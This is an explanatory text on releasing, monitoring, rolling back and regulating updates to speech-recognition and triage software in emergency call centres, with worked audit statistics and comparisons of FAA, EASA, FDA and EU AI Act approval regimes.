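A fixed model can go out of date within months. In *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026), researchers trained a text classifier on Telegram messages from January and ran it unchanged on later ones. Its error rate rose from 13.4% in January to 34.6% in May. The error rate of a second classifier, trained on Reddit posts from 2019, rose from 15.3% to 34.5% by 2023. Online topics change faster than street names, so a speech recogniser would probably decline more slowly.

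New names are the most predictable problem. In *EVA-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for voice agents, the agents that transcribed names and codes more accurately also tended to complete more tasks. A service can often add a name without retraining. Suppose a new housing estate has a street called Larkspur Way. An administrator adds the name to the recogniser's word list and a colleague checks the spelling. The centre then tests the recogniser on recordings of the new name and of similar old ones, because the recogniser may start to write "Larkspur Way" when callers say "Larks Way".

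The table compares this kind of reviewed change with continuous learning.

| | Reviewed vocabulary change | Continuous learning |
|---|---|---|
| What it can fix | Names and terms that someone has noticed are missing | Also accents, new equipment and changes in how people talk |
| What it can damage | Mostly words that sound like the new entry | Any word, through forgetting or wrong labels |
| How to check it | Recordings of the new word and similar ones | The full set of test calls, after every change |
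| How to undo it | Delete the entry | Restore a saved copy of the model, if there is one |

Word lists and correction rules can't fix every transcription error. *Model-Agnostic and Language-Agnostic Voice Pipeline Improvement for the Agriculture Domain* (2026) describes a system that repairs farming terms in transcripts of farmers' questions. Its fixed rules leave a wrong word alone if it is also a real word, because only the rest of the sentence can show which word the farmer meant. The system also can't repair a word that the recogniser never wrote down. To handle accents and new phone equipment, the supplier usually has to retrain the model. A dispatch centre can get most of the benefit by making frequent, reviewed vocabulary changes, retraining occasionally, and keeping the model locked between retrainings.

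### The order of release

An update that has passed its tests on recorded calls should reach the staff in stages:

1. Give the update a release number. The number covers every component and setting together, and a change to any of them creates a new number.
2. Run the new version on live calls while staff see only the old version's output. This is shadow running.
3. Release the new version to a few positions or one site, and keep the old version everywhere else.
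4. Compare the two groups, using limits that the service set beforehand.
5. Widen the release in steps, or withdraw it.

Shadow running can expose faults that don't appear in tests on recordings. The servers may be too small for the live load, as they were in the Copenhagen trial, or the new version may fail on the sound format of one phone network. Reviewers need to hear only the calls on which the two versions differ, as in tests on recordings. If the versions differ on 3% of 1,000 daily calls, reviewers hear 30 a day. The new version needs its own computing capacity, so that it can't slow the live one, and it must not send alerts or write to the dispatch record.

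Shadow running can't show how staff will react to the new output, because nobody sees it. A transcript that appears a second later than before may change what the call-taker asks next, and so the rest of the call. The service can find this out only by releasing the update to real positions.

The European emergency-centre pilots included some small releases of this kind. According to Gizikis and Lonergan, centres in Portugal first tried a noise filter on training calls, found they had to change some telephone settings, and then installed it at several positions. Call-takers heard strong background noise in only 400 of 11,322 calls, or 3.5%. At that rate, someone who takes 50 calls a day would need the filter less than twice a day. A trial should therefore last until it has covered enough relevant calls, rather than for a fixed number of weeks.

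A small release can't show whether rare errors have become rarer. If three of a centre's 30 positions have the new version, they handle about 100 of its 1,000 daily calls, and a critical-error rate of 1% means about one such error a day. Such a release can reveal crashes, long delays and prompts that confuse people. Staff should rotate between old and new positions on the same shifts, because if only volunteers on the day shift use the new version, differences in results may come from the staff or the time of day.

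The limits should include a few faults that end the trial at once, such as alerts that never reach the screen. A shift supervisor needs the authority and the means to withdraw the update at any hour without waiting for the supplier.

### Tracing an output to a version

During a staged release, two versions are live at the same time, so the date of a call doesn't show which one produced the transcript. The log entry for each output therefore needs to include the release number. A separate change record should give when each release went live at each position, who approved it, and the old and new values of every setting.

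These records are often kept in different places, because the telephone system, the recogniser and the translation service may come from three companies. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and based on three workshops and 87 papers, lists fragmented logs among the main barriers to monitoring. If every component records the same call number and their clocks agree, an investigator can combine the records.

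Some useful records exist only if the buyer asks for them. Microsoft uses its newest general speech model by default, so identical requests may go to different models in different months. Microsoft's *Choose a model for Custom Speech* explains that a customer can instead deploy a particular model, which stays fixed until the customer updates it, though only for a limited time. Microsoft's general models have their release dates in their names, so it is easy to log which one was used. According to Microsoft, the customer must select the option to record audio and diagnostic data when setting up the connection, and a later version of the programming interface allows this recording only for customers whom Microsoft has set up with their own storage.

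You can test the log by picking a call from last month, loading the release recorded for it and replaying the audio. The output should match the original, apart from any normal variation between runs.

### Refusing an update, and why rollback can fail

To refuse an update, an operator needs advance notice, the test results and a setting that stops automatic installation. The supplier also has to keep the current version running, and the contract should specify for how long. Refusing an update that contains security fixes may leave the system open to attack, so a buyer should ask the supplier to deliver those fixes separately from changes to the model.

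Rollback means returning the service to an earlier, identified version. It can fail if the service restores only part of that version. Suppose the old classifier flagged 17 of 20 cardiac arrests with a threshold of 0.5. The new classifier gives higher probabilities, so the supplier raises the threshold to 0.7. The update goes badly and the centre reinstalls the old classifier, but nobody resets the threshold. If only 12 of the 20 arrests score above 0.7 on the old classifier, sensitivity drops from 85% to 60%.

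Vocabulary is harder to roll back. Restoring last year's word list removes the streets that the centre has added since, but keeping the new list with the old recogniser creates a combination that nobody has tested. The centre can avoid this problem by testing that combination before it releases the update.

An outside model may no longer be available when the service needs it. Under Microsoft's *Custom speech model lifecycle*, a model that a customer has trained on its own data works for two years after the quarter in which the customer created it. In Microsoft's example, a model created on 22 May 2022 expires on 15 July 2024. After expiry, live requests still return text, but it comes from the newest general model for that language, which may transcribe local names and specialist terms less accurately. Requests to transcribe stored recordings fail with an error, which is safer because somebody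 will notice.

Restoring last month's copy of a continuously learning system removes everything the model has learned since, good and bad. If incorrect labels stay in the training data, the next round of training can bring the fault back. Rollback also doesn't change existing records, so staff have to use the log to find every transcript and note that the faulty release produced, and correct those that someone may still act on.

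A centre should rehearse rollback before it has to withdraw an update. It can restore the complete earlier release at one position, run a fixed set of recordings through that release, and compare the output with the results from when the centre accepted it. Timing the exercise shows how long callers would depend on a faulty version or on staff working without the system.

### What 20 audited calls a day can show

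After release, nobody knows the correct transcript of most calls. The most direct remedy is a random audit, in which people listen to a sample of calls and check the system's transcripts.

Suppose a centre takes 1,000 calls a day and audits 20 of them. After ten days, it has checked 200. If 1% of calls contain a critical error, the audit should find about 2. If an update raises the rate to 3%, it should find about 6. The actual count varies by chance, and the Poisson distribution gives the probability of finding *k* errors when the expected number is $\lambda$:

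$$P(k) = \frac{\lambda^k e^{-\lambda}}{k!}$$

If the centre sets its alarm at six errors, the chance of a false alarm when the rate is still 1% is

$$1 - \sum_{k=0}^{5} \frac{2^k e^{-2}}{k!} \approx 0.017$$

With 6 in place of 2, the same calculation gives about 0.55, so the audit misses a tripling of critical errors almost half the time. During those ten days, about 300 of the centre's 10,000 calls contain a critical error, compared with 100 before the update.

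| Calls audited each day | Alarm after ten days at | False-alarm chance at 1% | Chance of catching a rise to 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 errors | 5.3% | 71% |
| 20 | 6 errors | 1.7% | 55% |
| 40 | 9 errors | 2.1% | 84% |
| 60 | 12 errors | 2.0% | 95% |

If the chance of a false alarm is 1.7% in each ten-day period, the chance of at least one in a year, which has about 36 such periods, is about 45%. An alarm should therefore lead first to a larger audit, unless the errors are serious enough to justify withdrawing the update immediately.

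If the model changes every day, the 200 audited calls come from ten versions, 20 from each. Suppose one version has a critical-error rate of 3% and the other nine stay at 1%. The expected total is then 2.4 errors, and the alarm goes off only about 4% of the time. If it does go off, the centre can't tell which version has the higher error rate. There is a 54% chance that the 20 calls from the worse version contain no critical errors. To judge a particular version from the audit, the centre has to keep that version in place long enough to collect the calls.

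Twenty random calls will seldom include a caller who whispers or speaks a rare language, so the audit needs extra calls from these groups, just as the baseline does.

### Faster signals and their blind spots

Other signals cover every call and arrive sooner, but none of them counts critical errors.

Average confidence is the easiest measure to collect, and a sudden drop may point to a broken microphone or an unfamiliar accent. Huo and colleagues found that Whisper's confidence scores were poor at separating right words from wrong ones even in light noise. At the threshold where the two error rates were equal, about a quarter of the wrong words passed and about a quarter of the correct ones failed. Their correction method brought the scores closer to the true accuracy in heavy noise, but hardly improved this separation. Aggarwal, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting Whisper for Confidence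 Estimation*, did better by training Whisper to judge each word of a finished transcript against the audio. Average confidence also leaves out dropped words, which get no score, and it can rise after an update because the new model gives higher scores without being more accurate.

If staff correct the text less often, it may contain fewer errors, or staff may be too busy to read it. Asking them directly has its own bias. Participants in the workshops that Rao and colleagues at NIST describe warned that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy.

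Later records can serve as a check when there is no correct transcript. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes a hospital method in which a language model extracts diagnoses from radiologists' reports and compares them with an imaging system's predictions. The extracted diagnoses can be wrong, and a system's advice may change the outcome later used to check it. An emergency centre that checks transcribed addresses against where crews arrived has this second problem, because a wrong transcript may have sent the crew to the wrong place.

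A service can also watch for shifts in its input, such as more noise, longer silences or a different mix of languages. *A large-scale corpus of religious radio broadcast transcripts from webstream recordings* (2026) uses simple checks to flag clips with little speech, weak sound or distortion. A clear recording of a new street name would pass these checks even if the system transcribed the name wrongly. A large shift may also do no harm, and *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) notes that most research on medical AI detects shifts without assessing how they affect performance. In the Telegram experiment, a measure based on the classifier's uncertainty rose between January and March as the error rate climbed. It then stayed level until May, while the error rate rose from 27.5% to 34.6%.

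### Estimating errors without a transcript

Some researchers try to estimate the WER itself. Waheed, Atwany and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robust Approximation of ASR Metrics*, had a second recogniser transcribe the same recordings. They measured how far the two transcripts differed and how well the text matched the sound, and used human-transcribed recordings to train a program to estimate the number of errors from these measurements. They tested it with about 40 recognisers.

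| Recordings | Recogniser | Actual WER | Estimated WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical consultations | Whisper large-v3 | 18.7% | 12.0% |
| Medical consultations | Parakeet TDT 1.1B | 13.5% | 13.2% |
| Simulated air traffic control | Whisper large-v3 | 64.7% | 73.9% |
| Simulated air traffic control | Parakeet TDT 1.1B | 28.3% | 35.7% |
| Accented speeches in the European Parliament | Canary 1B | 23.2% | 12.1% |

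Waheed and colleagues state that their estimates came within ten percentage points of the actual WER in every test, but the last row and several of their other results show larger gaps. The consultations are more worrying for anyone judging an update, because the estimate moved in the wrong direction. A clinic that replaced Whisper with Parakeet would have cut its actual WER by 5.2 points, but the estimate would have risen by 1.2, so the monitor would have reported a decline.

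The method relies mainly on the second recogniser. Without it, the estimated number of wrong words was off by roughly three times as much on average, whereas leaving out the comparison between text and sound made almost no difference. If both recognisers write "Hill Lane" for "Mill Lane", the estimate will miss the error.

This weakness also occurs outside speech. *ODD* (2025) reports that methods for estimating accuracy from unlabelled data often overestimate it, especially after large changes in the data. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) attributes the problem to relying only on the model's own outputs, and adds an outside model as a second reference. A service that does this should also log the outside model's version, because an update to that model may be mistaken for a change in the speech system.

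Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Read What You Hear*, start from the transcript and ask how well it explains the sound. They use a speech synthesis model to calculate the probability of the recorded speech *y* if the transcript *x* were correct:

$$\mathrm{READ}(x,y) = -\log P(y \mid x)$$

A lower score means that the transcript matches the recording better. When Li and colleagues used the score to choose among Whisper's five proposed transcripts of each recording, the WER on telephone conversations fell from 15.0% to 11.9%. The score also rises at the point in the recording where text and sound disagree, so reviewers could use it during shadow running to find the passages where the old and new versions differ most. It ranks transcripts but doesn't give an error rate, and it can't distinguish Reid Street from Reed Street, which sound the same. Li and colleagues haven't yet established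 how well it separates missing words from wrong ones.

A service can also play the same set of recordings with known transcripts through the live system every night, including some noise-only files that should produce no text. A model in *Whisper-Aware LLM* wrote text for 4.5% of such files, so a jump from that rate to 25% after a night with no planned update would suggest that someone had changed a component. Small sets can mislead, and *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), which tested dictation with 20 clips per language, treats differences of a few points as chance. The nightly set also stays the same when callers change, so it can't show that a locked model is going out of date.

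These signals are most useful for choosing which calls people should listen to next. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) suggests that human reviewers start with the cases a model is least certain about. The centre should keep those calls separate from the random audit, because calls picked for being suspicious will have a higher error rate than the service as a whole.

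### Measuring human review

Suppliers often name the dispatcher or clinician as the final safeguard. A service can measure this safeguard by counting how many of the system's critical errors staff correct before anyone acts on them. If an audit finds six critical errors and staff had corrected four, they caught 67%. With so few cases, though, the true share could be from about 22% to 96%. Simulated calls with planted errors can provide more cases.

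The share of errors that staff catch may fall as the system improves, because people check less carefully when they seldom find anything wrong. Suppose the old version makes a critical error in 3% of calls and staff catch 80% of them, which leaves 0.6% of calls with an uncorrected error. If the new version makes a critical error in only 2% of calls but staff catch 60% of them, 0.8% of calls are left with an uncorrected error, and the service is more dangerous than before. After an update, the centre should therefore measure again how many errors staff catch, including on night shifts and during busy hours.

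### Working without the system

Staff also need a way to carry on when the system fails, and a way to tell that it has failed. An alert system that has stopped working looks the same as one that has found no emergency, so the screen should show whether the software is processing the current call. If the transcript freezes, the screen should mark it as out of date.

The fallback has to cover overload as well as breakdown. In Ludwigshafen, the translation software ran on 12 desktops but could process only four calls at once. A fifth caller who spoke no German would have needed a staff member who spoke their language or a telephone interpreter. A centre should know how many interpreters it can reach at short notice, and how many extra call-takers it needs when staff have to type everything themselves.

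These skills fade without practice. Ramos, in *Governing AI in emergency communications*, expects that dispatchers may become supervisors who step in on complex calls while AI handles routine ones. If that happens, they will get less practice at the ordinary calls they would have to take over if the system failed. Regular sessions with the system switched off, first in simulation, would show whether staff can still take an address and recognise a cardiac arrest as quickly as before.

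### Reporting an incident

Staff should report a critical error even if someone caught it in time, because the next person may miss it. The report should include the call number, the release number, what the caller said, what the system wrote and what staff did. Someone should save the audio and logs before the service rolls back the update or the files are automatically deleted.

The service then has to find out whether other callers are affected. It can search for calls that the same release handled in a similar way, and limit or withdraw the function while it looks. It should report the error to the supplier within a fixed time, and the supplier should warn other customers who use the same component. These steps should not wait until engineers have found the cause.

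Procedures for reporting problems outside the service are less settled. Participants in the NIST workshops didn't know where to report problems with a model's behaviour, as opposed to security flaws, and Rao and colleagues cite research showing that each public incident database uses its own criteria. A service can settle its internal procedure in advance by naming one person who receives reports at any hour, decides who else must know and has the authority to stop the system.

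## How aviation, medicine and European law approve software that changes

A service with its own release procedure decides which updates to accept. Makers of aircraft equipment and medical devices must also satisfy a regulator, and from December 2027 the EU's AI Act will place duties on suppliers of some emergency-call systems. The table compares four regimes. The regulators in it are the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether medical devices may go on sale.

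| Regime | What may change after approval | Who approves it | What evidence it takes | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US aircraft | The designer may replace a trained model with a new version; learning in flight has no accepted route yet | The FAA | Safety assurance for every version, scaled to the harm a failure could do | The rules and any special conditions, but seldom test results |
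| EU aviation (draft rules) | Still under discussion; earlier guidance covers only models that stay fixed in use | EASA or a national authority | Assurance of the AI, human factors and ethics | The draft and its supporting papers |
| US medical devices | Changes listed in an authorised plan; other significant changes need a new application | The FDA, once, when it authorises the plan | Tests and pass marks that the manufacturer fixed in advance | A summary of the plan, without trade secrets |
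| EU emergency-call AI (from December 2027) | Changes that the supplier planned and documented at the first assessment | Usually the supplier itself | A technical file and declared accuracy | An entry in an EU database |

### Why aviation separates learned AI from learning AI

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* is a plan, not a regulation. It was first officially released in August 2024, according to slides from the FAA (2024). Aircraft software must still meet existing rules, which require the designer to show that equipment performs its intended function and that any failure has acceptably small consequences. The agency expects these rules to work for some kinds of AI too.

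The roadmap distinguishes learned AI, which is a locked model, from learning AI. The developer of a learned AI may record data in service, retrain the model and release the result, but each new version has to go through safety assurance. The time this takes limits how often the model can change, so a supplier that retrains every month would need an assurance process it can complete every month.

Learning AI continues to change while it operates, so nobody can examine each version before use. The FAA suggests that either assurance could be part of the learning process, or something in the operating environment could keep the system safe whatever it learns. Either approach might require new regulations, with active monitoring or repeated certification. The agency treats this as a lower-priority research topic and expected it to remain at the earliest stage of readiness for more than three years.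 It also worries that a system may learn inaccurate information, as a speech recogniser does when it trains on its own wrong transcripts.

Learned AI is also hard to approve because engineers normally check aircraft software by tracing every part of the design back to a requirement. They start with a requirement for the aircraft and derive requirements for each system and component from it. Suppose a display must show the flight level that a controller has spoken. In conventional software, an engineer can point to the instructions that do this, but a neural network spreads the work over thousands or millions of weights, and no single weight corresponds to the requirement. The FAA concludes that existing software guidance is inadequate here, and proposes extensive stress tests of the component, followed by further tests of the system and the aircraft.

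How strict those tests must be depends on the consequences of failure. Aviation sorts failures into five classes, from catastrophic to no safety effect, each with a matching design assurance level. The FAA wants companies to gain experience with AI in functions where a failure would be minor, then move to more critical ones. It expected that agreed methods for highly critical learned AI might be possible in three to five years. It also considers that a method suited to scheduled passenger flights could impose an undue burden on a small drone.

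Two other points in the roadmap apply almost directly to speech systems. The first is that the FAA treats it as a safety matter if a system that monitors pilots' health works better for some ethnic groups than for others. The designer must show that the system works for the entire pilot community. A speech recogniser that fails on one accent raises the same issue.

The FAA warns against describing AI as a copilot or colleague, because this blurs who is responsible for a failure. When automation takes over a person's task, responsibility shifts from the operator to the system's designer. Suppliers of speech systems, by contrast, often stress that the dispatcher or clinician makes the final decision.

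The roadmap covers aircraft and related systems, so it wouldn't apply to a recogniser in a control tower. The FAA's *Certification Research Plan for AI Applications*, which Congress ordered in 2018, found that traditional software assurance for air traffic control and the rest of the national airspace system did not cover the part of a system that learns from data.

### What EASA has proposed

EASA is further along with rules for AI, but they are still in draft. It published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). The proposal would create detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, and EASA presents it as a response to the AI Act.

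According to Aviación al Día's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025), the draft covers Level 1 systems, which assist a person, and Level 2 systems, which work together with one. It includes models that developers train by supervised learning, which uses labelled examples, or by unsupervised learning, which needs no labels. Developers can complete either kind of training before release, so these terms leave open whether a model may learn in service. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to each area of aviation.

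EASA's earlier concept paper on Level 1 and 2 machine learning is stricter. It covers only models that stay fixed after approval and leaves learning in operation for later. A developer who follows it can retrain a model and seek approval for the new version, much as the FAA expects, but can't let the model change itself in service.

EASA's work covers more of air traffic control than the FAA's roadmap does. EASA lists the regulations on air traffic services, controllers' licences and ground equipment among those that may be amended. In slides from November 2025, it also addresses feedback loops by comparing its own objectives with an AI Act requirement to look for bias, especially where "data outputs influence inputs for future operations".

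### How air traffic control adapted speech recognition to an airport

Most research on air traffic controllers' speech has trained recognisers separately from live use. MALORCA, an EU-funded project led by the German Aerospace Center from 2016 to 2018, adapted a speech recogniser to approach control in Prague and Vienna. Each airport has its own waypoints, airlines and accents.

The researchers used self-training on stored recordings that came with radar data, which most services lack. Radar shows which aircraft are in the area and where they are flying, so the system could work out which commands were plausible at that moment. A transcript in which a controller told a low-flying aircraft to descend to a much higher level was probably wrong.

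*Semi-supervised Adaptation of Assistant Based Speech Recognition Models for Different Approach Areas* (Kleinert et al., 2018) reports that the share of commands the system recognised wrongly fell from 7.9% to under 0.6% in Prague and from 18.9% to 3.2% in Vienna. These figures exclude commands that the system rejected as doubtful. Such rejections matter less for safety, but the controller still has to enter those commands by hand.

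MALORCA learned from recordings before anyone used the adapted recogniser, so in the FAA's terms it produced learned AI. The same is true of two later projects, HAAWAII and STARFiSH. HAAWAII, which ran from 2020 to 2022, developed recognition for London's terminal airspace and for Icelandic air traffic control. It added pilots' speech, which cockpit noise makes harder to recognise, and tried to detect wrong read-backs. STARFiSH used a simulator to test speech recognition for controllers who direct aircraft on the ground at Frankfurt. None of the three projects shows that a recogniser can safely change itself during live control.

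An emergency centre could use the phone network's estimate of a caller's location in place of radar, though with limits. The estimate can help to reject a transcribed address ten miles away, but it can't distinguish Mill Lane from Hill Lane if both are near the caller. Some callers also report an emergency somewhere else, so a distant address may be correct.

### When a speech tool counts as a medical device

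Whether medical-device rules apply to a speech system depends mainly on what its manufacturer intends it to do. The same recogniser can be office software in one product and part of a medical device in another.

In the United States, software is generally a medical device if its purpose is to help diagnose, treat or prevent disease. In 2016 Congress excluded several kinds, including administrative software and some software that stores and transfers patients' records. It also excluded software that makes recommendations to health professionals, under two conditions that are important for dispatch. The software must not analyse a medical image or certain kinds of signal, and the professional must be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, without relying primarily on the software.

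A live cardiac-arrest alert fits that third exclusion badly. It warns the dispatcher of a likely arrest, she has seconds to respond, and a probability from a neural network gives her little to review. A dispatcher without clinical training may also not count as a health professional. If the software analyses a caller's breathing or tone of voice, the condition about signals could also rule out the exclusion. A supplier of such an alert should therefore be able to explain in writing why its product is or isn't a device.

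Other dispatch functions are easier to classify. A program that transcribes calls so that staff can search them later has no medical purpose of its own. A program that checks, after a call has ended, whether the call-taker followed the script looks more like quality control than diagnosis. Its classification may change if it starts to show prompts about the patient's condition during calls.

Medical scribes, which draft a clinical note from a conversation, can fall inside or outside medical device regulation. US suppliers have generally sold them as documentation tools outside it. NHS England took a stricter view of summaries in its 2025 guidance on ambient scribes. It considered plain transcription probably not a medical device function, but a product that uses generative AI to summarise the consultation likely to be a device. A summary can leave out a symptom or present a possible diagnosis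 as definite, and the next clinician may rely on it. In EU law, too, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment can be a device, and its class rises with the harm that a wrong decision could cause.

An update can turn a product that was not a medical device into one. Suppose a hospital buys a scribe that only writes notes, and six months later a release adds suggested doses. The hospital may now be using an unauthorised medical device, although its contract is for office software. Release notes should therefore list new functions separately from changes in accuracy, and the hospital should be able to keep a new function switched off until someone has checked its legal status.

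### The FDA's plan for changes after approval

A manufacturer that wants to change a US medical device must normally submit a new application if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. For software that improves every few months, this can mean many applications. Since December 2022, federal law has allowed an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes future changes when it applies to sell the device, and the FDA reviews the plan and the device together. The manufacturer can then make those changes without applying again, provided it follows the plan.

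The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which the agency issued in August 2025. It followed a first final edition of December 2024. Both describe a plan in three parts:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance that the changed device must achieve.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will make, test and release each change, with pass marks set in advance.
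- The impact assessment sets out the benefits and risks of each change, alone and together with the others, and how the tests will control those risks.

In the December 2024 edition, the FDA asks that the plan list a limited number of specific changes. "Improve the model with new data" would be too vague, because nobody could say in advance how to test it. The changes must also keep the device within its intended use. Possible changes include retraining to improve accuracy, accepting sound from a new model of microphone, or supporting a group of patients for whom the manufacturer previously had too little data.

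The manufacturer's plan must state whether people or software will make each change, and whether every customer will get the same change or each hospital will end up with its own version. The FDA calls changes that software makes automatically "continuous learning" and is willing to consider plans that include them. It recognises that they add complexity and suggests that manufacturers set limits on what these changes may do. The FDA is more open to such changes than the FAA, though a device that could warn a doctor about a drug is also easier to switch off than one that controls an aircraft in flight.

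The protocol contains some protections that speech services could copy. Test data must stay separate from training data and should generally come from different sites. The manufacturer must compare each new version with both the original device and the last modified one, which guards against gradual decline across approvals. If a change misses its pass mark and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, the manufacturer must record the failure and leave the change out. It may repeat the test if an investigation finds a cause unrelated to the plan, a condition meant to keep companies from repeating a test until it happens to pass.

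If a manufacturer departs from an authorised plan, its device would generally count as adulterated and misbranded under US law, and the FDA can seek to seize it or obtain an injunction. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), a law firm's summary of the August edition, also distinguishes changes covered by a plan from those that still require a new application.

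In the FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar about the December edition, staff stressed that plans are optional. They also explained that the agency doesn't review a modified device again if the manufacturer followed the plan, so the evidence for the new version stays with the manufacturer unless the FDA has another reason to examine it. Healthcare Dive reports that the FDA has already authorised plans through all three of its main routes to market.

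*Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (Paulsen, Jacobs and Adebowale, 2025), slides for the same webinar, gives the FDA's example of software that highlights possible cancers during imaging with a special drug. The plan allows the manufacturer to make detection faster, as long as sensitivity and specificity stay above set levels. A retrained version that processes images 20% faster and performs equally well needs no new application, but a version for use with a different dose of the imaging drug does need one, because the plan does not mention that change.

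### A plan for adding drug names

A comparable plan for speech might cover an ambulance device that listens to spoken drug orders, writes them down and warns the crew if a dose looks dangerous. The warning makes it a regulated device. Suppose it recognises 500 drug names and its maker wants to add up to 40 a year as ambulance services adopt new medicines.

Adding a name to the list could significantly affect safety here, because a wrong name could trigger a false warning or prevent a necessary one. In a device that only wrote notes, the same change might be too small to need a plan, and the manufacturer would just record it in its quality system.

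| Part of the plan | What the company writes |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Add up to 40 drug names a year for adult patients, all from the national list of approved medicines. Engineers make the change, and every customer gets the same version. |
| Protocol: data | For each new name, 300 people from ambulance services outside the training data say it in a realistic order, with siren or engine noise. Two pharmacists check the reference text. |
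| Protocol: retraining | Add the name and its pronunciations to the vocabulary, then retrain only the part of the model that recognises drug names. Leave the dose limits alone. |
| Protocol: performance | The device must get each new name right in at least 285 of the 300 recordings. It must never confuse listed pairs of similar names in the test. On 2,000 orders with old names, accuracy may not fall more than 0.5 percentage points below the original or the previous version. |
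| Protocol: release | Send customers a list of new names and known confusions two weeks ahead. Install at three sites first, and keep the previous version ready for rollback. |
| Impact assessment | New names help crews record treatment, but may displace old names that sound alike. The pair tests address that risk, and the 2,000 orders check for wider damage. |

Suppose one new name is hydroxyzine, an antihistamine. The device already recognizes hydralazine, which lowers blood pressure. Staff have confused these two names in handwriting and speech for years. The company has to test whether the device mistakes either name for the other, because adding the new name may cause it to write hydroxyzine when a paramedic says hydralazine.

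In the test, the device writes "hydralazine" for five of the 300 recordings of "hydroxyzine". It gets the other 295 right, above the pass mark of 285, but it fails the pair test. The company removes hydroxyzine, retrains the device and runs the complete test again with the other 39 names, because nobody has tested the retrained version.

Even if the system made no confusions in 300 independent recordings, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, by the rule of three. For a dangerous pair, the company might have the device show both names and ask the paramedic to choose. The plan would have to describe this in advance, because it would change how crews use the device.

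The comparison with the original device matters in later years. If two successive updates each lose 0.3 points on the old orders, each passes the comparison with the previous version, but the second fails the comparison with the original because it is 0.6 points worse.

The company might want the device to recommend a dose, support orders for children or learn automatically from paramedics' corrections, but this plan would not cover those changes as it covers a new drug name. The company could propose learning from corrections in a revised plan, but it would have to define what the device may learn, how software would reject a wrong correction, and what happens if two ambulance services teach the device different things.

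The plan lets the manufacturer change the device without asking the FDA again, but it gives ambulance services no right to refuse the change, so they need that right in their contracts. A service that stocks none of the 39 drugs gets the added risk of confusion without any of the benefit.

### Emergency calls under the EU AI Act

The AI Act sets its strictest requirements, short of a ban, for uses it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists many of these uses, including evaluating and classifying emergency calls, dispatching emergency services or setting their priority, and triaging emergency patients. Read naturally, the list covers software that predicts a cardiac arrest from a live call and prompts the dispatcher.

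It is harder to say how the Act treats a program that only transcribes or translates calls. Such a program doesn't classify the emergency, and the Act exempts some systems that perform a narrow procedural task or merely prepare for a human assessment, unless they profile people. But if the program's text goes straight into another program that sets priorities, an error in the text can give a call the wrong priority. A supplier that relies on the exemption should explain how people and other programs use its text.

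These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties for uses in Annex III now begin on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products under other EU safety laws on 2 August 2028. Until the duties apply, an emergency centre that wants the same protections has to write them into its contract.

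Under Article 15, suppliers of systems that continue to learn must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must take measures against such feedback loops. One example is a recogniser that trains on its own transcripts and writes "Hill Lane" more often each month. The article doesn't set a limit for the remaining effect or prescribe a test. A supplier could comply by keeping learned changes out of the live system until people have checked them, or by excluding the system's own output from training.

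The same article requires suppliers to declare accuracy levels and the metrics used in the instructions for use. A supplier might meet this requirement by reporting only a word error rate, from which a dispatcher can learn little about how accurately the system recognises addresses. Buyers will still have to ask for figures on critical errors.

Under Article 43, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". Changes to a learning system don't count as substantial if the supplier determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. This resembles the FDA's plan, but for emergency-call systems the supplier normally carries out the assessment itself, and no authority reviews the planned changes before release. National authorities can investigate later.

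A centre that makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system can become its provider under the Act, and so take on the supplier's legal duties without meaning to. If a centre retrains a purchased model on its own calls, or uses a general transcription product to set priorities, it should settle who is responsible before it starts. Adding a street name through a menu the supplier built for that purpose should carry much less risk, because the supplier foresaw the change.

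The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, applies to high-risk systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the duties begin, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A major update can therefore end a system's exemption. This gives suppliers a reason to postpone large changes or describe them as small, so buyers should judge an update by its test results rather than by the supplier's description.

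The Act applies to speech tools in aircraft mostly through EASA's own rules, which must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account. That is why EASA's draft refers to the Act even though aircraft makers will deal with EASA.

### Approval without published evidence

Even when a product is regulated, the buyer often won't get the test results that unregulated suppliers withhold. In its December 2024 guidance, the FDA recommends that public summaries describe the planned changes, the test methods, the pass marks and how users will hear about updates, but it allows manufacturers to leave out trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The FDA doesn't review each change made under the plan, so the public summary may describe the device as it was before the first update.

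Labelling partly fills this gap. The FDA recommends that it include a summary of current performance and of the data behind each change, and suggests a version history as one way to inform users. A hospital can therefore ask for the current label and compare it with last year's. If the sensitivity is the same to one decimal place after four updates, the label may be out of date.

In aviation, the FAA and an applicant usually work out the tests for a new technology in issue papers, which they don't publish. If existing rules don't fit the technology, the agency can publish special conditions that state what the design must achieve. Outsiders can then read the standard, but probably can't find out how close the system came to failing it.

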